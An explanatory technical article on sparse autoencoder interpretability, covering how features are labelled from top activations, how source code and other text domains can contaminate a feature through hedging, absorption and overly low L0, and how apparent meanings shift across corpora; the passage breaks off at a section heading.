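# Contamination of interpretable language-model features by source code and other training-data domains

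## What a feature is, how it gets its name, and what contamination means

To predict each piece of text, a language model computes thousands of numbers. Nobody chose what those numbers should stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One of their main methods splits the numbers into "features" and gives each a short name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code error". An engineer can then look up a feature by name, watch when it becomes active, and turn it up or down to change what the model writes.

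A feature is contaminated when it carries the name of one concept but much of its activity comes from a kind of text that does not express that concept. Source code is a likely cause. No study appears to have measured how often this happens across a whole dictionary of features, so anyone judging the risk has to rely on evidence of related failures, such as names that are plainly wrong or features whose apparent meaning changes with the text researchers run through the model.

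### From text to features

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an update and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists 4,096 numbers per token and 36 layers for the Qwen3-8B model. Halfway through those layers, a token's vector holds whatever the first 18 have computed about the token and the text before it. The model's prediction depends on the total after the last layer.

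Reading such a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A probable cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. Interpreting the model then requires recovering these directions.

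A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose, on the vectors of a finished language model. Write $x$ for one token's vector, with $D$ numbers in it, and $F$ for the number of features, which is much larger than $D$. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

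Here $w_i$ is a list of $D$ learned weights, $w_i \cdot x$ is the sum of their products with the entries of $x$, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $c$ is a learned constant. Each $d_i$ is a vector of length $D$, the direction of feature $i$ in the model's internal space, and $\hat{x}$ is the approximation to $x$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use:

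$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the training tokens, and double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second term penalizes every active feature, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking an activation and lengthening the direction to match. After training, researchers rescale each direction to length one and multiply its activation by the direction's original length. The formulas below assume this rescaling.

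Some designs replace the penalty on active features with a fixed limit. The Qwen Team's SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. For Qwen3-8B, those features come from a dictionary of about 64,000 and approximate a vector of 4,096 numbers. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, with the rest left as error that no feature explains.

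Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Training rewards a feature for helping to rebuild vectors with few active features, so one feature can end up covering different kinds of text. Each feature comes out of training as a numbered direction, and a separate procedure names it later.

### How a feature gets its name

The usual procedure has three steps. Researchers run a corpus through the model and record how active the feature is on every token. They rank the passages and keep the few on which it is strongest, its top activations. Then a person, or more often another language model, reads those passages and writes a short label for what they have in common. For feature $i$ and corpus $C$, the selection step looks like this:

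$$\mathrm{Top}_K(i, C) = \underset{S \subset C,\; |S| = K}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{s \in S} a_i(s)$$

where $a_i(s)$ is the highest activation of the feature on any token of passage $s$, and $K$ is the number of passages to keep. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give a close relative of this formula under the name MaxAct; theirs ranks passages by how far the model's vector points along the feature's direction.

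Language models do most of the labelling because there are too many features for people to label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 200,000 with earlier methods. It also found the machine-written labels similar to human ones. This suggests that models can label about as well as people, but it is little evidence that the passages they label from are representative, since a person and a model who read the same twenty unrepresentative examples can agree on the same misleading name. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, sensibly treats public labels as a cross-check and not as ground truth.

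Because the formula includes the corpus $C$, changing the corpus changes the top activations and may change the label, even though the feature stays the same. Templeton and colleagues drew their example passages from two public collections, The Pile (without its books3 portion) and Common Crawl, instead of Anthropic's own training data. They warn that these collections contain none of the "Human" and "Assistant" dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, so the examples may not reveal what a feature specialised in such dialogue does.

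Samples are also small. Neuronpedia is a public website that displays features with their labels and top activations. Its pages on Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, draw on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. That is about 3.1 million tokens from a corpus of 627 billion, or roughly one in 200,000. Its pages on Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, draw on 36,864 prompts of the same length.

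Two cases in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how much such a sample can miss. Liu and colleagues fed a Gemma model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, in short fixed contexts, instead of using a corpus. For a feature in layer 6, the strongest token overall was "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. It ranked first in five of six contexts and second in the other, yet it appeared in none of the examples available on Neuronpedia. For a feature in layer 18, Neuronpedia's 45 examples mostly showed the English word "the", while the vocabulary scan found Italian "nei" and "nella" and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, a pattern of words for "in the". Liu and colleagues note that the missing tokens may well occur in the underlying corpus. But a labeller would not see them in the examples, which is enough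 to make a label wrong.

Labeling a feature from only its strongest activations is a further limitation, because a label that fits the twenty strongest passages perfectly can fit the next several thousand rather badly. Templeton and colleagues also sampled passages at random from activation bands evenly spaced between zero and the feature's maximum. They chose four features with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the proposed interpretation. Strong activations matched very well, and weaker ones matched less well. The researchers expect very weak activations not to matter much.

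### Changing a feature to see what it does

Top activations reveal what turns a feature on, and Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond to something reliably and have no function at all. To find out what a feature does, researchers interfere with it. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vectors while it generates text:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

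The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. In ablation, they take out whatever the feature was contributing:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Templeton and colleagues do both by "clamping", fixing the feature's activation at a chosen value and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Clamping a feature to zero is called ablation. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Values around a hundred times the maximum tend to make the model repeat one token.

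Ablation and steering test different things, because ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, while steering imposes the feature's direction everywhere, including on text that would never have activated it. A feature's effect on the output may also differ from its label, even when the label correctly describes the inputs that activate it. Among 215 Gemma features for which Liu and colleagues had well-supported descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% were activated by one concept and promoted a different one. The two concepts were usually related, as when a feature active on tourism promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". A few pairs were hard to explain, such as a feature that responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". These results concern labels in general, not code in particular, but they mean that odd behaviour under steering does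 not by itself prove contamination.

### Contamination, with an invented example

A feature is contaminated when a substantial part of its activation comes from text of some domain that does not express the labelled concept. A domain is a kind of text, such as code, legal writing or fiction. (The same word has an older and unrelated use in machine learning, for test questions that leak into training data.)

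A hypothetical feature is labeled "admitting uncertainty". It activates most strongly on forum posts and interviews in which people say they don't know. Someone could add up all its activation over a large mixed corpus and break down the total by type of text.

| Kind of text | Example | Part of total activation | Expresses the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | "Honestly, I couldn't tell you" | 50% | Yes |
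| Code comment admitting uncertainty | `# not sure why this works` | 15% | Yes |
| Other code comment | `# increment the counter` | 20% | No |
| Bare syntax | `for i in range(n):` | 15% | No |

The domain share of code, the fraction of activation that comes from code of any sort, is 50%. Contamination is the 35% in the last two rows. A programmer who writes "not sure why this works" is admitting uncertainty, just as someone in an interview might, and a feature that detects this is working correctly. If all the code activation came from comments like that one, the domain share would still be 50%, but there would be no contamination. Measuring contamination therefore requires reading the code passages as well as counting them.

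How much contamination counts as "substantial" depends on how the feature is used. Suppose a company runs the invented feature over its own codebase to find places where programmers had doubts. With the prose excluded, only 15 of the remaining 50 parts of activation come from real admissions of doubt. The other 70 per cent of the signal is noise, even though the feature looked tolerable on a mixed corpus and flawless in its top activations.

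A line of code directly below the comment "not sure why this works" may activate the feature because the model's vector still carries information from the comment, and it would be harsh to call that contamination. Judging an activation therefore requires reading the passage up to that token, not just the token itself. Even careful readers might disagree about a variable called `maybe_user` or a comment reading "TODO: check this".

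Contamination also depends on the feature's label. Neuronpedia has a Llama Scope feature that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labeled "comment syntax in code". Comments cannot contaminate that feature, because the label refers to them. If we renamed the invented feature "admitting uncertainty, and miscellaneous code", it would no longer count as contaminated, but the direction $d_i$ and the results of steering with it would stay the same.

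### Three things that look similar

A wrong label is the simplest problem that can be mistaken for contamination. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for training a model to write better labels, includes two examples from Neuronpedia. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. It responded to the Dart programming language, particularly terms such as "package:flutter". Another had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Each feature arguably responds to one fairly specific thing, so a better label fixes the problem. When a feature is contaminated, its label correctly describes much of its activation, so the fault is harder to notice and rewording the label cannot remove it.

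Some features have several unrelated meanings, like the neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. An accurate label for that neuron would list all four. Such features can be hard to separate from contaminated ones. If the invented feature responded to uncertainty and to every comment marker, one could say it had two meanings, or one meaning and a contaminant. The second description is more useful when the extra passages share the surface appearance of a domain but no concept that anyone would have looked for.

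A feature that is active on both prose and code is not contaminated if it represents a concept they share. Templeton and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet has features active both on code with security vulnerabilities and on abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. The code and the prose have the same subject, so a high domain share of code is expected. Treating every feature active on both prose and code as contaminated would exclude some of the most interesting ones.

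### Why code is a likely contaminant

Code looks different from other text in a corpus because brackets, indentation, semicolons and comment markers recur on almost every line. Models evidently represent this syntax, since Templeton and colleagues found features for so many elements of it that, displayed together, the features resemble the coloured highlighting in a programmer's editor. But code is also full of ordinary language. A comment such as "this should probably be enough" uses the same words as a forum post and appears a token or two away from pure syntax. Legal text also has a distinctive form, but it doesn't switch between formal notation and casual English every few lines as code does.

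The training data also contains a lot of code. *The Pile* (2021) describes an 825 GiB collection of 22 sources, which Bricken and colleagues used to train both their small model and its SAEs. GitHub, the main public host of source code, supplies 95 GiB, or 7.59% of the bytes after weighting. Neuronpedia's Gemma pages use *Pile Uncopyrighted*, a copy whose maker removed five subsets of books, subtitles and web text over copyright. None of the five was code, so GitHub's share rises to roughly 10%, calculated from the original proportions. The Llama Scope pages use Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B*. Its documentation lists 5.2% of the data as coming from GitHub and another 3.3% from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where programmers paste code into their prose.

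If Neuronpedia's samples have the same proportions, about 1,300 of the Llama prompts and 3,700 of the Gemma prompts come from GitHub. Either set is large enough to fill a list of twenty top activations many times over. The GitHub figures are an imperfect measure of code, because repositories also contain documentation in plain English, and tutorials across the web contain code.

For several popular SAEs, even this information is unavailable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists SlimPajama as the training data for Llama Scope, but lists the data for Gemma Scope, its successor Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen-Scope as "proprietary". A Gemma Scope feature therefore gets its direction from one mixture of text and its public label from another. Google has not published the first mixture, so nobody outside the company can tell whether code made up 5% or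 30% of it.

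## How training can mix a text domain into a concept: theory and training experiments

Code ends up inside a feature for uncertainty only if an SAE with the mixed feature reaches a lower training loss than an SAE with separate features for code and uncertainty. The amount of code in the corpus alone does not determine this. The sparsity penalty can favor the mixed feature because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. A shortage of features can also favor it, even without a sparsity penalty.

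### A worked example

Suppose a language model represents uncertainty and code along two perpendicular directions. On the comment "not sure why this works", uncertainty has strength 3 and code has strength 4, so the model's vector is (3, 4) in those coordinates. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has activations of 3 and 4, and its sparsity penalty, usually known as an L1 penalty, is $(3 + 4)\lambda = 7\lambda$. If a single feature along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) replaces those two, an activation of 5 reconstructs the vector exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the penalty falls to $5\lambda$.

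The merged feature does worse on text that contains only one of the two ingredients. The readings below assume an encoder that projects the model's vector onto the merged direction, with no offset.

| Text | Vector (uncertainty, code) | Two separate features | Merged feature | Merged feature's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment admitting uncertainty | (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Code without uncertainty | (0, 4) | 0 and 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
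| Prose admitting uncertainty | (3, 0) | 3 and 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

For instance, the merged feature reconstructs bare code, (0, 4), as 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56), which is 2.4 away from the original vector.

A labeller could reasonably call this feature "admitting uncertainty", perhaps adding "in code", because code comments that admit uncertainty fill its top activations, at 5 each. Bare code comes next at 3.2, ahead of every forum post at 1.8. If the strengths were reversed, with 4 for uncertainty and 3 for code, forum posts would activate the feature at 3.2 and bare code at 1.8. The contamination would then be among the weaker activations, which labellers seldom check.

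### When merging does not pay

Whether merging lowers the loss depends on how often the two directions occur apart. Write $p_{\text{both}}$, $p_{\text{code}}$ and $p_{\text{prose}}$ for the shares of tokens of the three kinds in the table. Taking the activations at face value (a real penalty also shrinks them a little), one merged feature beats two clean ones when

$$\lambda\,(2\,p_{\text{both}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{code}} + 1.2\,p_{\text{prose}}) \;>\; 5.76\,(p_{\text{code}} + p_{\text{prose}})$$

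The left side is the reduction in penalty, and 5.76 is the squared error, 2.4². If bare code and uncertain prose are equally common, comments containing both ingredients must outnumber those two kinds combined by between two and three to one when $\lambda = 1$, and by about 28 to one when $\lambda = 0.1$.

In real text, people often express uncertainty in ordinary prose, and most code contains no such statements, so the penalty alone is unlikely to merge a common concept with code in general. It might more plausibly merge a concept with a narrower pattern, such as the wording of a software licence with the comment markers that often surround it.

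Spare features make a full merger even less favorable. With three features, an SAE can keep a clean one for uncertainty, a clean one for code, and a third along (0.6, 0.8) that is active only when both are present. A ReLU encoder can do this with weights of (5/3, 5/4) and an offset of −5, which give 5 on the comment and 0 on the other two texts. If the clean features stay off on the comment, the SAE reconstructs all three texts exactly, and the sparsity penalty on the comment is $5\lambda$ instead of $7\lambda$. The third feature is not contaminated, provided its label is something like "uncertainty in code comments". But the feature labelled "uncertainty" now misses every comment that expresses uncertainty, so searching a codebase with it would find nothing.

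### Too few features in the dictionary

In practice the penalty may not be the main cause. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, used a toy model with artificial vectors built from known directions. They placed two directions, A and B, at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with room for only one feature. A was present in a quarter of the vectors. When B occurred independently of A, the feature matched A. When B occurred only alongside A, in a fifth of the vectors containing A, the feature included a component of B about a quarter as large as its component of A. A stronger penalty did not help, because including B does not make the feature active more often.

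Reconstruction error explains the result. In one case that Chanin and colleagues analysed, A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with B on 10%. If the feature's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with A, tilted towards B, and both have strength one, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A clean feature has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.1. The error is smallest at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. Tilting the feature to this angle raises the error on the more common input but lowers it by more on the rarer one. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging.

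They also tried looser pairings. When B was twice as likely with A as without it, hedging appeared under a weak penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.001) but not under a strong one (0.1). When B was half as likely with A, the feature acquired a negative component of B, which a stronger penalty did not remove. The negative case could matter for code, since many concepts are rarer in code than in prose. A feature for such a concept might point slightly away from code and respond too weakly to comments that express the concept, and its low domain share of code would not reveal the problem.

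When the SAE had two features for the two directions, it recovered both perfectly in the loosely paired cases, even with the weak penalty. This is probably because the penalty was too small to favor merging them. In the positively correlated case, A and B appeared together on 5% of inputs and apart on 27.5%, so by the inequality above, a full merger would lower the loss only if $\lambda$ were at least 1.25.

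Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer features than the model has concepts, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it for 250 million tokens, alongside a copy with no additions. If an old feature had been carrying part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old direction should shift along the new one. Their measure is

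$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old features and $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s direction in the enlarged SAE and in the copy. $P_{\text{new}}$ projects that difference onto the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below. It declined as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero.

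In one case involving code, they added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and it came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages, which tell a browser where to find the page's formatting. The old feature that changed most had been active on `rel`, an HTML attribute that web developers use mainly for such links. This is decent evidence that one code pattern can leak into the feature for a related one, but weaker evidence for contamination as the previous section defined it, because both features were about code. The measure $h$ does not distinguish domains, so we cannot use it to work out how much of the remaining hedging involves code and prose.

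### Absorption in larger dictionaries

Making the dictionary larger reduces hedging but encourages a different failure, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named absorption. The paper's toy model had four directions and an SAE with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when B occurred only with A, A's feature switched off whenever B was present, and the direction of B's feature became the sum of A and B. The SAE still rebuilt every vector, but it used one active feature for A and B together instead of two, which lowered the sparsity penalty.

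The researchers then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their main example concerns spelling, not code. A Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 was active on words starting with "s", but not on "short", which had its own feature. To find where the spelling information had gone, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's vectors, to detect words starting with "s". The "short" feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the probe's direction as the main feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of spelling information. Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablation had little effect once the researchers had removed the probe's component from the feature.

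If absorption works the same way across domains, a feature for some pattern of code comments could carry part of a concept such as uncertainty without its label showing this. The uncertainty feature would then look less contaminated by code than the model's own representation of uncertainty, because the other feature would represent uncertainty in code instead. Counting activations would not reveal either problem.

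A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, is meant to prevent absorption by making the first few hundred features rebuild the vectors on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. Those inner groups are in effect small SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the two faults can partly cancel if training gives the inner groups less weight. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. But in a toy model where B-like directions occurred at different rates, no single weighting worked for all of them, so reweighting seems to be only a compromise.

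### Too few active features at a time

Even a large dictionary can learn a feature that merges a concept with a text domain if only a few features can be active on each token. Suppose the 3-4-5 example has no penalty and two features, only one of which can be active at a time. With two clean features, the best reconstruction of the comment leaves out the uncertainty, for a squared error of 3² = 9. A clean uncertainty feature and the merged feature together reconstruct the comment and the prose exactly, with a squared error of 5.76 on bare code. If the three kinds of text are equally common, the pair with the merged feature has the lower average error. The merged feature is active on uncertain comments and on bare code, and labellers would probably name it after the comments.

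In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed the effect at a larger scale. They used a toy model, where the true L0 (the average number of active features per input) is known. The model had five directions, two of them present on average, and the first was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and lowered its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and its features for the other four directions each gained a component of the first direction. When the correlations were made negative, these components became negative too.

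Their larger toy model had 50 directions with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5 every feature was mixed to some extent, whereas at 18 many remained correct. The researchers also built an SAE by hand from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, higher than the 2.73 of the trained SAE, whose features were incorrect. Choosing the SAE that rebuilds the vectors best at a given sparsity, a common way of comparing SAEs, would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary when the L0 is below the true value.

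If L0 starts too low, correcting it late in training does not fully repair the SAE's features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong. When they began at 20 and lowered it, the SAE recovered the true directions.

Nobody knows the true L0 for real models. The researchers estimated it by checking how strongly feature directions overlap with arbitrary inputs, reasoning that a clean feature should have little to do with most text. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 32,768 features, the estimate was about 200 to 250, and SAEs near that range also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The Qwen-Scope SAEs allow 50 or 100, so they may be too sparse as well, though the right L0 may differ between models and layers. There may not even be a single right L0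 for one model and layer, since some of the Gemma features seemed cleaner at 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that in those with lower L0, a few features tend to supply a larger share of the total activation. Among SAEs for GPT-2 Small, this pattern held in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. The dominant features were also less interpretable and more redundant. These results are consistent with sparse SAEs combining several things in their dominant features, but they are correlational, and Zhang and Wang's measure does not separate code from other text.

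### What toy models leave open

These experiments are convincing about mechanism because the researchers know the right answer in advance. For the same reason, they cannot show whether a real model has separate directions for uncertainty and for code. A real model might represent "a programmer expressing doubt in a comment" as a distinct concept, and a feature for it would then correctly capture that concept rather than merge two others.

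Researchers can easily misidentify the true features even in artificial data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested whether the L1 penalty leads SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the underlying features. After a reader worked through the mathematics in the post's comments, one of the researchers conceded that the first dataset's true features were not the intended ones, so the SAE was not really learning combinations there.

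The toy models also simplify what a domain is. Code changes vocabulary, punctuation and layout over thousands of tokens, so it is probably correlated with many directions at once, rather than adding one direction to an otherwise ordinary token. This could make mixing worse than in a model of five or 50 directions, or it could give the SAE so many examples of code without the concept that it learns to separate the two. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume that concepts correspond to straight directions, but language models don't represent everything that way.

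### Changing the training data

If mixing depends on what occurs together, changing the corpus should change the features. In an early test, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens each. One used the Pile and the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE reconstructed the model's activations better on its own kind of text. On the conversations, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile-trained one 75%, and on the Pile the figures were almost exactly reversed.

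Better reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are clean, but the researchers also looked at a particular concept. They took the average difference between the model's vectors on harmful and harmless requests, which other work had linked to refusal, and tried to rebuild it from a few features. One feature from the chat-trained SAE rebuilt it more accurately than 32 from the Pile-trained SAE. The chat-trained SAE's two strongest contributors were active on the tokens at the end of harmful requests. One of the Pile-trained SAE's top three was active on newlines and formatting tokens, often in text about chemistry.

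That last feature seems to mix a domain and a layout into what should be a feature for harm. However, Kissane and colleagues described their interpretations as shallow, trained only one SAE on each dataset, and drew every example from chat data. Their result shows that suitable training data can give a concept a sharper feature within its own domain. They did not test whether the sharper feature would stay inactive on code or legal text.

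An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept at least, the SAE's training text mattered more than which version of the model it was trained on.

Training a new SAE for every domain is expensive. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, proposed a cheaper method called SAE Boost. They freeze an existing SAE, run it on text from one domain, and train a second SAE of 1,024 features on whatever the first fails to rebuild:

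$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the second SAE's approximation to the error $e$. The researchers tested chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates, but not code. For a Qwen model, the explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry and from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian, with about five more active features per token. Results on general text changed by less than 1%.

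Some of the new features seem to represent specific concepts, such as hydrogen chemistry or the thermal stability of compounds. In an automated test of label accuracy, the chemistry features scored 0.75 and the original features scored 0.67. But the researchers tested the new features on chemistry text and the original ones on general educational text, so part of the difference may reflect which text is easier to describe.

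SAE Boost cannot fix a feature that is already contaminated, because the first SAE stays frozen and its activations don't change. In the 3-4-5 example, the merged feature leaves an error of (−1.92, 1.44) on bare code. A second SAE trained on code could learn the direction (−0.8, 0.6) and reconstruct that error exactly with an activation of 2.4. The total error would then be zero, but the merged feature would still activate at 3.2 on bare code.

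Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the new domain does change the old features, but it also makes the SAE much worse at reconstructing general text. When Koriagin and colleagues tried it on the debates, explained variance reached 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text. They did not test whether a feature that used to respond to two domains now responded to one.

### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

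Engineers often train an SAE on a base model and then apply it to the version tuned for chat. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the features by training SAEs with 65,536 features on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using SlimPajama. The SAEs transferred well as measured by unexplained variance, which rose by about 5% with the switch to chat data and by another 2–3% with the switch to the chat model as well.

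The individual features transfer less well. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens on which the two vectors differed most, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap is presumably higher on the remaining tokens. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2b, they listed the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in each version, and only five appeared on both lists.

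So a label written from a base model's activations may not describe what the feature responds to after tuning. A feature could become contaminated, or stop being contaminated, while its direction stays the same. The experiments did not measure domain shares, so how often this happens with code is unknown.

### Training the same SAE again

Repeating a training run with different random starting weights might expose contamination if it were an accident of one run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across runs. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features, varied more than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

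Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They matched the features of two runs as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of their directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. TopK SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M scored about 0.80 and were among the most consistent designs, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and measures, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. An average of 0.80 can also include many poor matches. The rarest features averaged 0.514, compared with 0.964 for the most common.

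Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features respond mainly to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. But the small spaces they span can recur from run to run, even when each SAE divides them into features differently, so unstable features are not pure noise. Rare fragments of code syntax would count as rare surface forms, but the finding is about surface form in general.

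A feature that changes from run to run is a poor basis for a label, whatever domain it comes from. But a stable feature can still be contaminated. If a corpus contains uncertain comments and bare code in a mix where merging uncertainty with code reduces the training loss in one run, the same merger will reduce it in the next, and both runs can learn the same contaminated direction.

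## Comparisons across corpora: the same feature can seem to mean different things

Retraining an SAE can reproduce the same contaminated direction, and it takes more compute than keeping the direction and changing the text. For this second check, researchers run another corpus through the model, list the top activations again, and see whether the old label still fits. Because the model and the direction stay the same, any change in apparent meaning comes from the texts or the people reading them. The best-known test of this kind dates from 2021 and concerns single neurons, not SAE features.

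### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons whose meaning people could recognise in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model. The questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. This suggests that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps questions with a particular grammatical form.

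They then tried sentences from Wikipedia. Those that activated the feature most strongly opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a football stadium in June 2006 or a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, the strongest sentences had characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had looked at only one of the three corpora would have labeled the feature confidently, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

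To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers assembled 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 further items from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and they used the marker's final vector of 768 numbers as a summary of the sentence. They then ranked sentences by

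$$a_v(s) = v \cdot e_s$$

where $e_s$ is the vector for sentence $s$ and $v$ is a direction. If $v$ has a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere, $a_v(s)$ is the activation of one neuron. The researchers also ranked sentences along directions that they had picked at random.

Two people read each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, whether subject, wording or length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top activations or a random draw.

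| Where the ten sentences came from | Number annotated | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top activations along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences seldom produced patterns, so the readers were not simply imagining them. But the patterns changed with the corpus. The average neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. The samples are small, with five to eight sets of neuron sentences from each corpus. Patterns were also less reliable in the novels, where both readers found a pattern in three of six sets, than in the two Wikipedia corpora, where both found one in all 14 sets.

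The most damaging result is that readers found patterns along random directions as often as they did for neurons, even though nobody trained those directions to represent anything and there is no reason to think that BERT uses them. The patterns were also just as strong. When readers found one, it covered an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. A coherent list of top activations is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent something.

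### Why a random direction can look meaningful

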